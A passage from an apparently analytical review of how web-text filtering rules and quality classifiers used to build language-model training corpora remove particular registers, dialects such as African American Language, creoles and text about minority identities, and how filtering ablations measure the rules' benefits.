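| Hybrids of How-to-Instructions and Informational Description | 46.5% |
| Random sample of the collection | 45.7% |
| Description (part of Informational Description) | 45.2% |
| Opinion | 44.7% |
| How-to-Instructions | 44.7% |
| Narrative | 44.1% |
| Informational Description | 43.7% |
| Interactive Discussion | 43.1% |
| Spoken | 42.2% |
| News (part of Narrative) | 41.8% |
| Informational Persuasion | 39.3% |
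| Machine Translation | 37.4% |
| Lyrical | 35.8% |

The News model scored below the models trained on forum threads and on interviews, which is surprising because many people would consider edited journalism good training text. It did comparatively well on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The Opinion model did better than the reputation of opinion writing might suggest, and was especially strong on everyday knowledge, social situations and working out what a pronoun refers to.

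Opinion also helped in combination with other registers. An equal mix of the hybrids, How-to-Instructions and Description scored 46.6%, about the same as FineWeb. Adding Opinion raised the score to 47.5%, the best in the study. Adding Narrative as well gave 47.2%, then adding Interactive Discussion lowered the score to 46.4%, and finally adding Spoken barely changed it (46.5%). Every addition also reduced the amount of text from the other registers, so the drop after adding discussion doesn't prove that forum text is harmful.

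Myntti and colleagues trained only one model on each set, so chance could account for differences of a point or less, including part of the gain from Opinion. The ten-point gap between the random sample and Lyrical is much too large for that. But they point out that none of the benchmarks tests poetry, so Lyrical's score doesn't show that a model has nothing to learn from verse. The benchmarks don't test conversation either.

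A register's value also depends heavily on the benchmark. How-to-Instructions was among the best registers for physical reasoning and sentence completion but among the worst for MMLU. Wettig and colleagues found a similar split when they used hundreds of small models to predict the best mix of formats for each benchmark. The predicted mix for MMLU raised academic writing from 2.7% to 16.8% of the text. The predicted mix for HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, reduced academic writing to 1.9% and raised tutorials from 3.6% to 20.2%.

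These results can show what a model might lose if a filter removed a register, but none of them measures survival, so they can't show whether any filter actually removes one.

### Which registers the rules probably remove most

No published study appears to report how much of each register survives each stage of the C4, Gopher or RefinedWeb rules. Penedo and colleagues chose FineWeb's three extra rules from 16 candidates by training models on the filtered text, but this method doesn't show which registers each candidate removed. The ranking below is therefore a prediction based on how the rules work, and it starts with the registers most likely to be removed.

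| Register | Expected survival under C4 | Expected survival under Gopher and RefinedWeb | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyrical | Very low | Low | Lines lack end marks, and choruses exceed the repetition limits |
| Interactive Discussion | Low, with many lines missing from kept pages | Medium | Turns are short, and counters or one-word lines can exceed RefinedWeb's 5% limit |
| Informational Persuasion | Low | Low | Product pages are often short lists of noun phrases |
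| Spoken | Medium, often without speakers' names | High, unless names on separate lines exceed the 5% limit | Transcripts have full sentences but unusual layouts |
| How-to-Instructions | Medium, often without ingredients or commands | High for recipes, uncertain for manuals | Lists lack end marks, and some versions of the letter rule count punctuation |
| Informational Description | High for articles, low for tables | High for articles, low for tables | Tables contain few sentences and many numbers |
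| Opinion | High | High, except for short reviews | Most pages are continuous prose |
| Narrative | High | High | Most pages are continuous prose |
| Machine Translation | High | High | No rule tests whether a translation is good |

The prediction for Lyrical is the most certain because each cascade has several rules that tend to filter it out. The survival of Interactive Discussion is much harder to predict, because the effect of Gopher's length rule depends on how forums divide their threads into pages.

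If the ranking is right, the rules don't select registers by their value for training, at least as measured by the benchmarks that Myntti and colleagues used. News and machine translation would survive well because they consist of punctuated paragraphs, even though the models trained on them had weak results. Interactive Discussion would lose far more text than either, although the model trained on it outscored both of those models.

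Low survival for Informational Persuasion would be the hardest result to interpret, because the nine main classes in the HPLT v2 table don't include spam, and keyword-stuffed sales pages may get the same label as a carefully written brochure. Wettig and colleagues do have a separate category for spam and short advertisements, which still made up 2.2% of their corpus after filtering with RefinedWeb's rules. An auditor who labels unfiltered text should add such a category.

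## Comparing survival across dialects and communities

Among the C4, Gopher and RefinedWeb rules, only C4's blocklist of obscene words appears to have published removal rates by dialect. Evidence on the other rules is less direct and comes from the make-up of finished corpora, tests of quality classifiers, and a study of websites whose creators describe themselves.

### C4's blocklist

The dialect figures in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* come from a model trained on 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data on race and ethnicity. The model gives each document a probability for each of four categories, and the most probable category becomes the document's label.

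| Label | Removed by the blocklist | Survival relative to White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.62 |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.72 |
| Other | 7.2% | 0.99 |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 1 |

The first two ratios fall below the four-fifths convention from employment law. They also cover only pages that had already passed C4's other rules. If those rules had kept African American English at 0.8 times the rate of White-aligned English, the full set of filters would have kept it at 0.8 × 0.62, or about half, the rate of White-aligned English. Nobody seems to have published the actual ratio for those other rules.

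White-aligned documents make up 97.8% of C4, so the four rates imply an overall loss of about 6.3%, but the document totals give 7.6%. Perhaps the rates come from a sample, or the model could not label some documents. The discrepancy is small compared with the difference between 6% and 42%.

Deas and colleagues later ran the same model on both versions of C4. They found 447,032 documents labelled African American Language (AAL) without the blocklist and 280,604 with it, a loss of 37%. The blocklist removed about 8% of all documents, so AAL-labelled documents survived at 0.68 times the average rate. The 37% loss is smaller than the earlier estimate of 42%, possibly because the two teams prepared the text differently, which could change the labels of borderline documents.

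Many hip hop lyrics contain words on the blocklist, but lyrics do not explain most of the loss. Deas and colleagues looked for AAL-labelled documents that shared a run of eight tokens with a large collection of lyrics. Nearly 15% did in the version without the blocklist, and 12% did in the filtered version. The number of other AAL-labelled documents still fell by about 35%. The search misses lyrics with unusual spelling, but it would have to miss a great many to change this result much.

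The blocklist also changed which kinds of AAL remained. A second program searched for 17 grammatical features, and every one became less frequent after filtering. The zero copula, as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering but was far less prominent afterward. Deas and colleagues suggest that the loss may therefore affect speakers from different regions and classes unevenly.

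The blocklist removed some text that few AAL speakers would want a model to imitate. Three native speakers judged a sample from both versions and considered more of the texts inappropriate or stereotyping in the version without the blocklist. They also found AAL features more often in the texts the blocklist removed than in those it kept, so it may have removed more than 37% of genuine AAL documents.

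### Text about minority identities

A word list can remove writing about a group regardless of who wrote it. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* measured how strongly each of 22 sets of terms for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion was associated with removal from C4. Terms for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had the strongest association.

The researchers then read a sample of 50 documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". Among those with "lesbian", 22% were neither offensive nor sexual, and the figure for "gay" was 36%. Several discussed same-sex marriage or dating. With so few documents, each figure could be off by more than ten percentage points. In this sample, the blocklist mostly removed the kind of material it was meant to catch, but it also removed a sizeable minority of harmless pages.

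A broader sample of 100,000 removed documents gives a less favourable picture. Software sorted them into 50 clusters, and the 16 that were largely sexual held only 31% of the documents. Other clusters covered medicine, science, law or politics. The remaining 69% of documents weren't necessarily removed by mistake, because a cluster about politics can still contain abuse, but the figure does suggest that the list is a crude test for pornography. It was compiled to keep embarrassing words out of a search engine's suggestions, and those words can also appear in good medical pages.

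Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested C4's list and six other filters on sentences that named a real person. They drew five samples of about 103,000 English pages from an August 2024 crawl and looked up each person's gender and origin in a public database. The table shows the shares of mentions that four of the filters removed. "Post-colonial" covers people from former colonies and minorities such as African Americans.

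| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier trained on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The two harm filters, the word list and the toxicity classifier, removed women's text more often, while both quality classifiers removed men's more often. The quality classifiers remove far more text, so checking only the harm filters would give the misleading impression that the cascade disadvantages women. The word-list figures are probably too low for C4, which discards a whole page if any sentence contains a listed word.

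Part of the difference between men and women comes from pornography. Among Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not in the top five for Western women before filtering. The list also produces cruder errors. One of its five most frequent matches, "dick", is also a man's name.

The quality classifiers could not replace a harm filter. The one trained on pages linked from Reddit kept 69% of the sentences that a harm filter had flagged, compared with 55% of all the sentences.

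In a later audit, Stranisci and colleagues found that filters and guardrails (models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs) flagged mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans too often. The systems were trained on different definitions of harm, written by organisations on different continents, so the pattern probably doesn't come from one company's policy.

### AAL in twelve finished corpora

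Deas and colleagues also measured the share of documents labeled AAL in twelve mostly English corpora. The table also includes the version of C4 without the blocklist.

| Corpus | Documents labelled AAL |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 without the blocklist | 0.11% |
| The Pile | 0.08% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| OpenWebText | 0.03% |
| Dolmino | 0.03% |
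| FineWeb (sample) | 0.03% |
| OLMo-mix (sample) | 0.02% |
| DCLM-Baseline (sample) | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

More heavily filtered corpora generally have smaller shares. But the shares don't measure survival rates, because most of the corpora started from different text. OpenWebText consists of pages that Reddit users linked to, and only 3% of The Pile's documents come from Common Crawl. RefinedWeb and FineWeb both apply the Gopher rules, yet RefinedWeb's share is four times as high, so those rules alone can't explain FineWeb's low share. FineWeb's extra rules on short lines and punctuation, its choice of crawls, or its deduplication method might explain it.

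FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu make a better comparison, because Hugging Face built the second by selecting educational pages from the first. The AAL share fell from about 0.028% to 0.0009%, so documents labeled AAL survived the selection at roughly a thirtieth of the average rate. A quality classifier made the selection, so these figures don't show the effect of hand-written rules.

Two of the sampled percentages also don't match the published counts. For RedPajama-v2, the counts are 684,099 labelled documents out of about 176 million, which is 0.39% rather than the reported 0.18%. For OLMo-mix, the counts give 0.13% rather than the reported 0.02%. The reported percentages may be averages over files of different sizes. If the counts are right, OLMo-mix has about as much AAL-labelled text as RefinedWeb, and its place near the bottom of the table is misleading.

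A more serious problem is that most of the labels seem to be wrong. The three native speakers looked for AAL features in C4 texts from each range of the model's scores:

| Model's AAL score | Documents in C4 | Texts in which annotators found AAL features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| Above 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% |

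The model's labels become less accurate as its confidence score rises, probably because a page that lists rappers' names scores higher than a page of ordinary AAL conversation. Many earlier studies accepted only scores of at least 0.8 as a precaution, but in C4 the labels that meet that threshold are the least accurate.

These five ranges hold only about 60,000 documents, or a fifth of those labeled AAL in C4. Because there are four categories, AAL can have the highest score even when that score is below 0.5, and nobody checked the documents where this happened. An auditor would have to check them before correcting a survival rate for wrong labels.

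Even texts with AAL features may not come from AAL speakers. The annotators thought that a native speaker was unlikely to have written 51% of such texts in C4, and most of those did not look human-written. Together with the figures in the table, this means that only about one in five C4 texts scoring above 0.5 was plausibly written by an AAL speaker.

### Sixteen model-based filters

Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters to find out which might be responsible for these low shares. The filters include a language identifier, a toxicity classifier, several classifiers that compare a page with Wikipedia or other chosen text, and language models that rate quality. One system counts as four filters because it scores four criteria. All 16 are trained models, not hand-written rules like those of Gopher or C4, so the results can't show how a minimum length or a punctuation test affects AAL.

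In the first experiment, the team took texts from RedPajama-v2 that scored at least 0.8 for AAL and an equal number that scored at least 0.8 for White-aligned English. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the White-aligned texts higher average scores. Two of the other three used Wikipedia as their model of good text, which is surprising because the Gopher team worried that such classifiers would erase dialects.

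The threshold of 0.8 weakens the experiment. If RedPajama-v2 resembles C4, fewer than a third of the "AAL" texts had recognisable AAL features, and many may have been lists of search terms, which a filter should score below ordinary prose. The experiment also compared average scores without applying a cut-off, so it doesn't show how many texts of either kind filtering would remove.

The second experiment avoided the labelling problem by using AAL from known sources.

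| Source | Texts | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribed conversations | 11,787 | 60 |
| Hip hop and rap lyrics | 10,000 | 441 |
| Tweets | 50,000 | 20 |

Eleven of the 16 filters favored African American Language (AAL) conversations over both AAL lyrics and AAL tweets, and 12 favored the tweets over the lyrics. The filters' treatment of AAL text therefore depends heavily on its register. But the experiment included no mainstream conversations, lyrics or tweets for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of dialect from that of register.

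The three sources would probably rank differently under hand-written rules, because most tweets fall below Gopher's length minimum and most lyrics lack the punctuation that C4 requires.

Deas and colleagues think the choice of sources may matter more than the filters, because transcripts of natural AAL speech are scarce online. They could match only a few AAL-labelled pages in C4 to a category of website, and most of those came from entertainment sites.

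### Websites by creator

Lucy and colleagues studied actual heuristic rules, but they grouped pages by who had made the website, not by dialect. They searched 24 Common Crawl archives from 2020 to 2023 for websites with a page about their creator, such as one with "about-me" or "bio" in its address. They used these pages to label 10.3 million websites.

| Label | Method | Coverage and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
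| Topic | Software grouped the pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary | All websites |
| Individual or organisation | The address, or a classifier that used pronouns and personal names if the address was ambiguous | F1 score of 89% |
| Social role | A language model found phrases such as "I am a designer" | Roles for 78% of individuals, with an F1 score of 90% |
| Country | A program found place names and chose the country that came up most | 63% of websites, with 91% of labels correct |

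The next table compares the groups that lost the smallest and largest shares of their pages to the Gopher rules.

| Grouping | Least removed | Most removed | Survival ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Law, 19% | Fashion, 47% | 0.65 |
| Social role | Counsellor, 16% | Jewellery designer, 42% | 0.69 |
| Region | Northern Europe, 26% | Eastern Asia, 31% | 0.93 |
| Type of creator | Individuals, 25.9% | Organisations, 28.3% | 0.97 |

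The extremes for roles come from 780 groups and those for regions from only 15, so we would expect some of the extra spread among roles. Still, region makes much less difference than topic, and the results for roles also largely follow topic. After jewellery designers, the roles that lost most were production designers, retouchers, illustrators and concept artists, whose pages may contain more pictures than sentences. Hypnotherapists and psychotherapists, who tend to explain their work in prose, lost about 16%.

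Higher-paid occupations lost fewer pages, but the correlation between pay and survival was only 0.21, so pay accounts for about 4% of the variation among occupations. The correlation with prestige was weaker and not statistically significant.

The result for individuals is the best evidence that the rules don't simply favour polished institutional writing. Organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive than individuals' pages, and had fewer of Gopher's stop words. Under nearly all the filters in the study, organisations were still at a disadvantage when compared with individuals whose websites covered the same topic.

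Individuals' pages failed two rules more often than organisations' pages. The symbol rule removed 0.20% of individuals' pages and 0.11% of organisations' pages, and the rule on lines ending with an ellipsis removed 1.36% of individuals' pages and 0.99% of organisations' pages. Hashtags and trailing dots are typical of informal writing, so these two rules work against individuals. However, they affect too few pages to change the overall result.

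The sample of individuals is also limited to people who have their own websites and have written a page to introduce themselves, often because they sell a service. Their most common roles include artist, director, designer and photographer. The sample leaves out people who only post in forums or comment on other people's blogs, and the rules are most likely to remove the short, unpunctuated lines that such people write.

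### Regional Englishes and creoles

Under the Gopher rules, websites from Southern Asia lost 30% of their pages and those from Northern America lost 26%, so Southern Asian pages survived at 0.95 times the Northern American rate. Topic accounts for some of the regional differences. In Eastern Asia, 29% of websites fall into a cluster about industrial equipment, compared with 2.4% of the whole sample, and the rules remove 32% of the pages in that cluster. Eastern Asia's removal rate is three percentage points above the average, and the cluster accounts for about one of those points if its pages fail equally often everywhere.

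Language filters produced much larger regional gaps. Lucy and colleagues found that the CLD2 filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the pages it removed were bilingual, and others were in English but contained many foreign names. All four language filters still gave Asian websites the lowest scores after the team controlled for topic and page length. An earlier English check had already removed pages from the sample, so the full effect of language filtering is probably larger.

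A website's country is a poor guide to its dialect, since a company in Mumbai may publish in English that an American reader would not recognize as Indian. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) measured dialect from the text itself, using 1,813 pairs of American and British forms. Among the paired spellings, the American form accounted for 75% of uses in C4 and 77% in RefinedWeb. For paired vocabulary, the shares were 67% and 68%.

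These shares describe filtered text, so they don't show whether filtering changed the balance. It probably changed very little, because no C4 or Gopher rule depends on whether a writer uses "colour" or "color", and Gopher's eight stop words are the same in both varieties. Counting the same pairs in the uncleaned version of C4 could easily settle the question.

Creoles and pidgins are much more at risk of being filtered out because their grammatical words often differ from English ones. Nigerian Pidgin has about 120 million speakers, according to *Does Generative AI speak Nigerian-Pidgin?* (2024), but West African Pidgin was mainly a spoken language until the BBC launched a Pidgin news site in 2017, so there may be little text to filter.

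The available Pidgin text can be hard to distinguish from English. *Language ID in the Wild* (2020) gives the Pidgin sentence "He don accuse her family say dem inflate di value", or "He has accused her family of inflating the value" in English. The Pidgin sentence contains none of Gopher's stop words, while the English one contains two, "of" and "the". In formal writing, however, the two languages can be identical, as in the phrase "Structured, goal-oriented education".

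An audit that uses a language identifier to find Nigerian Pidgin would overstate how much of the language the filters remove. The identifier will label much of the formal Pidgin as English, so the audit will measure mostly informal Pidgin, which the stop-word rule tends to remove. *KréyoLID From Language Identification Towards Language Mining* (2025) notes that Nigerian Pidgin remains one of the hardest languages to detect even when several identifiers are combined, and that unstable spelling makes creoles in general difficult to detect.

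Some of this writing gets through C4, which has no stop-word rule. One lyric that Deas and colleagues found there begins "You go dey hear", which looks like Nigerian Pidgin, and its short phrases end in exclamation marks. The model had labelled it AAL. The annotators also found a passage in Hawaiian Creole with the same label, so a survival rate for "AAL" may partly reflect other communities' languages.

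*SLAyiNG* (2025) compares Dolma's quality and toxicity scores for sentences containing queer slang with how well the OLMo models, which were trained on Dolma, predict those sentences. The models did better on terms whose sentences had higher quality scores, but toxicity scores made no significant difference. The paper suggests that quality filters, more than toxicity filters, may explain why such slang is scarce in training data. This is weak evidence, because sentences with low quality scores may be harder to predict even without filtering, and the comparison doesn't measure how much slang either filter removed.

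No published test appears to give removal rates under the C4, Gopher or RefinedWeb rules for Indian English, Nigerian Pidgin or any English-based creole.

### How often builders check

Builders rarely report this kind of check, even for filters meant to reduce harm. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models, the latest from about the end of 2024. They sorted the harm filters into eight strategies, from word lists and toxicity classifiers to vague references to a company's safety policy. They found no mention of such a filter in the reports for ten of the models in their table, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3.

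Developers disclosed less about their filtering over time. The effect of C4's blocklist on dialects is known only because C4's builders released enough for others to compare the corpus with and without it. Most later developers published neither their filtering code nor its results. Stranisci and Hardmeier name Dolma as one notable exception to the general neglect of minority groups, because its builders checked their toxicity classifier on different dialects of English. The survey did not cover whether anyone had done the same for rules on length, punctuation or repetition.

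## Testing what the rules gain in model performance

Few builders check which groups their rules affect, but several have tested whether the rules improve models. They use filtering ablations, training small models that differ only in how their training text was filtered.

### How a filtering ablation works

The builder makes several copies of one pool of text, leaves one unfiltered as a baseline, and applies a different filter to each of the others. The builder then trains a separate model on each copy, using the same model size, settings and number of training tokens.

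The builder can compare the finished models on benchmarks, which are mostly multiple-choice questions, or on held-out text, which none of the models trained on. The usual measure on held-out text is prediction loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of that loss, and lower is better for both. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1 in 100 has a loss of about 4.6 and a perplexity of 100.

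| Project | Model size | Training tokens | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 1.2 billion parameters | 150 billion | 8 |
| FineWeb | 1.71 billion | 28 billion | 8 |
| DCLM | 0.4 to 6.9 billion | 8 to 276 billion | 53 |
| *FLUX* | 0.53 billion | 10.6 billion | 9 |

Results from small models seem to be a fair guide to results from larger ones. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), the paper on DCLM, compared ten ways of preparing data at several scales. The scores of models with 6.9 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with those of models with about 400 million parameters, and 0.96 with those of models with 1.4 billion.

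### Gains from whole sets of rules

In *FLUX*, a model trained on text that had passed only address and language filters averaged 41.76% on the benchmarks. Adding a standard set of document rules raised the average to 44.24% and removed 45% of the tokens. The final pipeline, which adds line cleaning and drops C4's blocklist, reached 45.45%. Each score comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance. When the paper measures each stage in turn, the score rises by only 1.2 points after filtering and by another 3.0 after the deduplication that follows, so the apparent gain from rules depends on where in the pipeline the builder measures it.

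Comparisons between finished corpora are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on four corpora and scored them on 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 matches random guessing and 100 is perfect. RefinedWeb scored 36.9, RedPajama 35.3, Dolma 35.0 and C4 34.2. Because RefinedWeb scored highest, they adopted its rules for DCLM.

But RefinedWeb also extracts its text from the raw pages, while the other three start from Common Crawl's plain-text version. When Li and colleagues applied RefinedWeb's rules to both kinds of text, at a smaller scale, models trained on the plain-text version scored at least 3.4 points lower. That exceeds the 2.7-point difference between RefinedWeb and C4, so extraction could explain the whole difference. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may explain part of the difference.

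The gains may also disappear with enough computing power. Mohri and colleagues trained models on their whole 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, on versions filtered by single rules or by RefinedWeb's full set, and on the output of DCLM's complete pipeline. Small or briefly trained models did better with filtering. Models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered text after many passes over it. At every level of compute, at least two other versions gave better results than the one filtered for repetition.

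For a full-sized crawl, the researchers project that models trained on unfiltered text would overtake those trained on text filtered by RefinedWeb's rules at about 10³⁰ operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for a frontier model. Filtering is therefore still worthwhile for most builders, but the result suggests that the discarded text has some value for training.

### Gains from single rules

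In Dolma's tests, C4's punctuation rule alone performed better than the full set of either C4 or Gopher rules, on both benchmarks and perplexity. Combining the punctuation rule with Gopher's rules gave the best results, and Soldaini and colleagues adopted that combination.

It isn't clear which version of the punctuation rule they tested. The main text describes a rule that removes paragraphs without end punctuation, but the datasheet describes one that removes a whole document if more than half of its lines lack end punctuation. Seven of the twelve lines in the washing machine thread lack it, so the second version would discard the whole thread, while the first would keep the other five lines.

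FineWeb's tests gave a different ranking. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark, Penedo and colleagues found that the punctuation rule gave the largest gain of any single C4 rule. But C4's other rules together did better than the punctuation rule, and removed about 7% of tokens instead of 30%. C4's blocklist may explain the disagreement with Dolma, because Penedo and colleagues don't list it among the rules they tested. The two teams also started from text cleaned in different ways, and a rule can add little if earlier steps have already removed the pages it would catch.

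From the 50-odd statistics they had compared, Penedo and colleagues drew 16 candidate rules for FineWeb. They tested each candidate by training two models on different random samples and averaging the scores. These are some of the results:

| A page passes if | Tokens removed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| At least 12% of its lines end in punctuation | 10.14% | 42.85% |
| Few of its characters are in duplicate lines | 12.47% | 42.78% |
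| At least 12% of its lines end in punctuation, or none do | 5.82% | 42.72% |
| At most 67% of its lines are short | 3.37% | 42.65% |
| Its most frequent runs of two to four words stay within stricter limits than Gopher's | 56.71% | 42.58% |
| At most half of its lines are short | 11.17% | 42.53% |
| Its lines average at least nine words | 4.47% | 42.27% |

They chose the first, second and fourth rules in this table. Together, these raised the average score by "about 1%", which could mean one percentage point or a relative gain of 1%, or about 0.4 points. (A rule on average line length has a listed score of 42.93%, which would be the highest of all. It appears near the bottom of a list that is otherwise in descending order, so it is probably a misprint.)

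The third row is the most relevant to lyrics and chat logs because its rule keeps pages on which no line ends in punctuation. It scores only 0.13 points below the chosen rule. Those pages held 4.3% of the tokens, and removing them brought a gain too small to distinguish from chance. If each of eight benchmarks has 1,000 questions, the standard error of one model's average score is about half a point. Using the same questions for every model makes comparisons more precise, but 0.13 points is still a very small difference.

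### The case for keeping the rules

The argument for the rules is that, for a given training budget, a model learns more from clean text than from text mixed with spam. Dolma, FineWeb and *FLUX* all show gains over unfiltered or lightly filtered text, and DCLM's results suggest that dataset rankings found with small models carry over to larger ones. Dialect speakers who ask a model about medicine or tax law also benefit if it knows more. A builder could reasonably accept a smaller share of some registers for these gains, particularly if another source can supply them.

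This is a good argument for filtering but a weaker one for any particular rule. A set of ten rules can raise the average score even if three of them do nothing, and FineWeb's candidate rules mostly differ by a few tenths of a point. Other methods may also produce the same gain. *CuraWeb* reports that its rules alone gave about the same benchmark performance as its full pipeline, which adds model-based filtering and keeps twice as much text.

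The usual design also doesn't penalize a rule for discarding text, as long as enough remains, because every model trains on the same number of tokens. In FineWeb's tests, the rule that removed 57% of tokens scored 42.58%, the same as a version of the short-line rule that removed less than 4%.

### What benchmark averages leave out

A larger problem is that the benchmarks contain little dialect or conversation. They test school science, general knowledge, what pronouns refer to and everyday reasoning, nearly always in edited standard English. A model could get much worse at understanding AAL without scoring lower on any of them.

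Adding a few dialect questions wouldn't solve this. Suppose 20 of 10,000 questions are in AAL and a model's accuracy on them falls from 50% to 25%. Its overall score falls by 0.05 percentage points, too little for a builder to notice.

Penedo and colleagues chose benchmarks on which small models did better than guessing, with stable scores that improved steadily during training. These are sensible criteria for detecting small differences between datasets, but they don't ensure that the tests cover how people write. The team acknowledges that tests closer to how people use language models might be more reliable.

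For Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues tried keeping each Reddit post as a separate document, joining comments into dialogues, and joining whole threads. Separate posts gave the best benchmark results, so they split the threads up. They suspect that the artificial formatting of the joined versions hurt the models, and they may be right. But none of the benchmarks tests whether a model can follow a long discussion between several people, so a model wouldn't have scored higher for learning how replies relate to one another.

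FineWeb-Edu provides the clearest evidence that benchmark scores can rise while a model gets worse at informal text. Training on it instead of FineWeb raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37% and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. Penedo and colleagues also measured perplexity on many kinds of held-out text. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Held-out text | Perplexity, FineWeb | Perplexity, FineWeb-Edu | Change in prediction loss |
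|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets labelled African American | 247 | 575 | +0.85 |
| Tweets labelled white | 99 | 192 | +0.67 |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 | +0.23 |
| Research papers | 12.2 | 10.2 | −0.18 |

Both sets of tweets became much harder for the model to predict, so most of the damage is probably due to register. The loss rose by 0.18 more for the tweets labelled African American, which may be due to dialect. A quality classifier that keeps about 9% of tokens caused these changes, and a single hand-written rule is far milder. The figures are evidence of what benchmarks miss, but they don't measure how much harm the rules do.

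Mohri and colleagues summarise *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) as finding that filtering with a quality classifier may improve benchmark scores but not prediction loss on high-quality text.

Measuring loss doesn't help much if the held-out text has the same gaps as the benchmarks. Mohri and colleagues measured it on C4 and FineWeb-Edu, which had already been filtered, and on Cosmopedia, which is machine-written. Models trained on unfiltered text did better even on these tests, which if anything favoured the filters, but the results don't show how unfiltered text would affect performance on dialect or conversation.

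### Poor fit to diverse text

Another of Dolma's experiments seems to supply the missing evidence. Soldaini and colleagues trained models on 150 billion tokens from each of six corpora and measured the models' perplexity on Paloma, a collection of text from hundreds of sources. Models trained on The Pile or Dolma fitted this text much better than models trained on C4, RefinedWeb or the English part of mC4 (a multilingual version of C4).

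A narrow range of sources may explain the poor fit of the three corpora better than filtering does, although C4 and RefinedWeb both use strict rules. All three come entirely from web crawls, while The Pile and Dolma add books, code, research papers and other sources. A model that has never trained on a collection of papers will probably do badly on papers, however its web pages were filtered. Paloma gives equal weight to the domains within each source, so specialised text counts for more than it would in a random sample of the web.

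Dolma's make-up supports this explanation. Web pages that passed Gopher's rules and the punctuation rule supply 81% of its tokens, so if such rules were enough to cause a poor fit, Dolma should have had one too. Soldaini and colleagues attribute the difference to sources outside the web. DCLM's results are consistent with that. Replacing a third of the training text with Wikipedia, books, code and similar sources raised benchmark scores by 2.2 points for C4 and 1.4 for RefinedWeb.

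Filtering could still have contributed. To separate the two explanations, a builder would have to compare filtered and unfiltered text from the same crawl, with no other sources added to either.

### An ablation for each register and dialect

A fairer test would measure what each rule does for each group, as well as for the average:

1. Start with one pool of English pages that has gone through extraction and deduplication but no other rules.
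2. Make one version with the full cascade, one with no rules, and one for each rule that leaves out only that rule.
3. Train at least three models on each version, with different random seeds and the same number of tokens.
4. Measure benchmark averages and the prediction loss on held-out text from each register and dialect.

For each rule and group, the result to report is

ΔL = loss with the full cascade − loss without the rule

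A positive ΔL means that the rule makes the model worse at predicting that group's writing. A builder can compare this increase in loss with the rule's benchmark gain. If leaving out the punctuation rule lowers the benchmark average by 0.1 points but greatly reduces the loss on conversation, the rule is hard to justify.

Like the sample for a survival audit, the held-out text has to be collected before filtering. It also has to come from websites that contribute nothing to the training text. It should exclude menus and spam, so that predicting them doesn't improve a model's score.

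Each dialect sample needs a comparison sample in the same register, so AAL conversations should be compared with other conversations. Comparisons between groups should use loss per character rather than loss per token, because a tokeniser may split unfamiliar spellings into more tokens.

Holding the token count fixed isolates the effect of the text mix, but hides the effect of having less text. A second set of runs could measure that by training each model on all the text in its version of the pool. The builder should also try dropping overlapping rules together, such as those for length, stop words and repetition, because if only one is dropped, the others still remove most of the pages it fails.

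The test will be least sensitive for the smallest groups. If leaving out a rule raises a dialect's share of the training text from 0.10% to 0.15%, a model trained on 28 billion tokens gets only 14 million more tokens in that dialect. A measured effect near zero would therefore be weak evidence that the rule is harmless.

The test requires a manageable amount of compute. Ten rules require 12 versions, each trained with three seeds, for a total of 36 models. Li and colleagues estimate that training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 28.8 billion tokens takes 240 hours on an H100 processor, so all 36 would take about 8,600 hours. FineWeb's ablations took an estimated 80,000. Smaller models would need less compute, but the evidence that they predict the results of larger ones covers benchmark averages, not loss on dialects.

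None of these studies includes such a test. Li and colleagues call fairness an important direction for extending DCLM. Dolma comes closest, because its appendix plots perplexity for the different rule sets on AAL tweets and on the International Corpus of English, which samples national varieties. But it gives the results only as curves, and the experiment compares whole sets of rules and one added rule instead of leaving out each rule in turn.

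Some of this testing requires no new training, because Penedo and colleagues have released all the models from their FineWeb ablations, including those used to test the punctuation and short-line rules. Anyone with suitable samples of conversation and dialect could measure the models' prediction loss on those samples.

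## Recovering text the rules discarded

Builders can recover lost text in several ways, which need very different amounts of time and computing. Changing a threshold takes minutes once an audit has produced a pass record, while rewriting billions of pages with a language model takes a cluster of GPUs. The cheaper methods are worth trying first because they save money and most of them keep the writer's own words.

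### Loosening or dropping a rule

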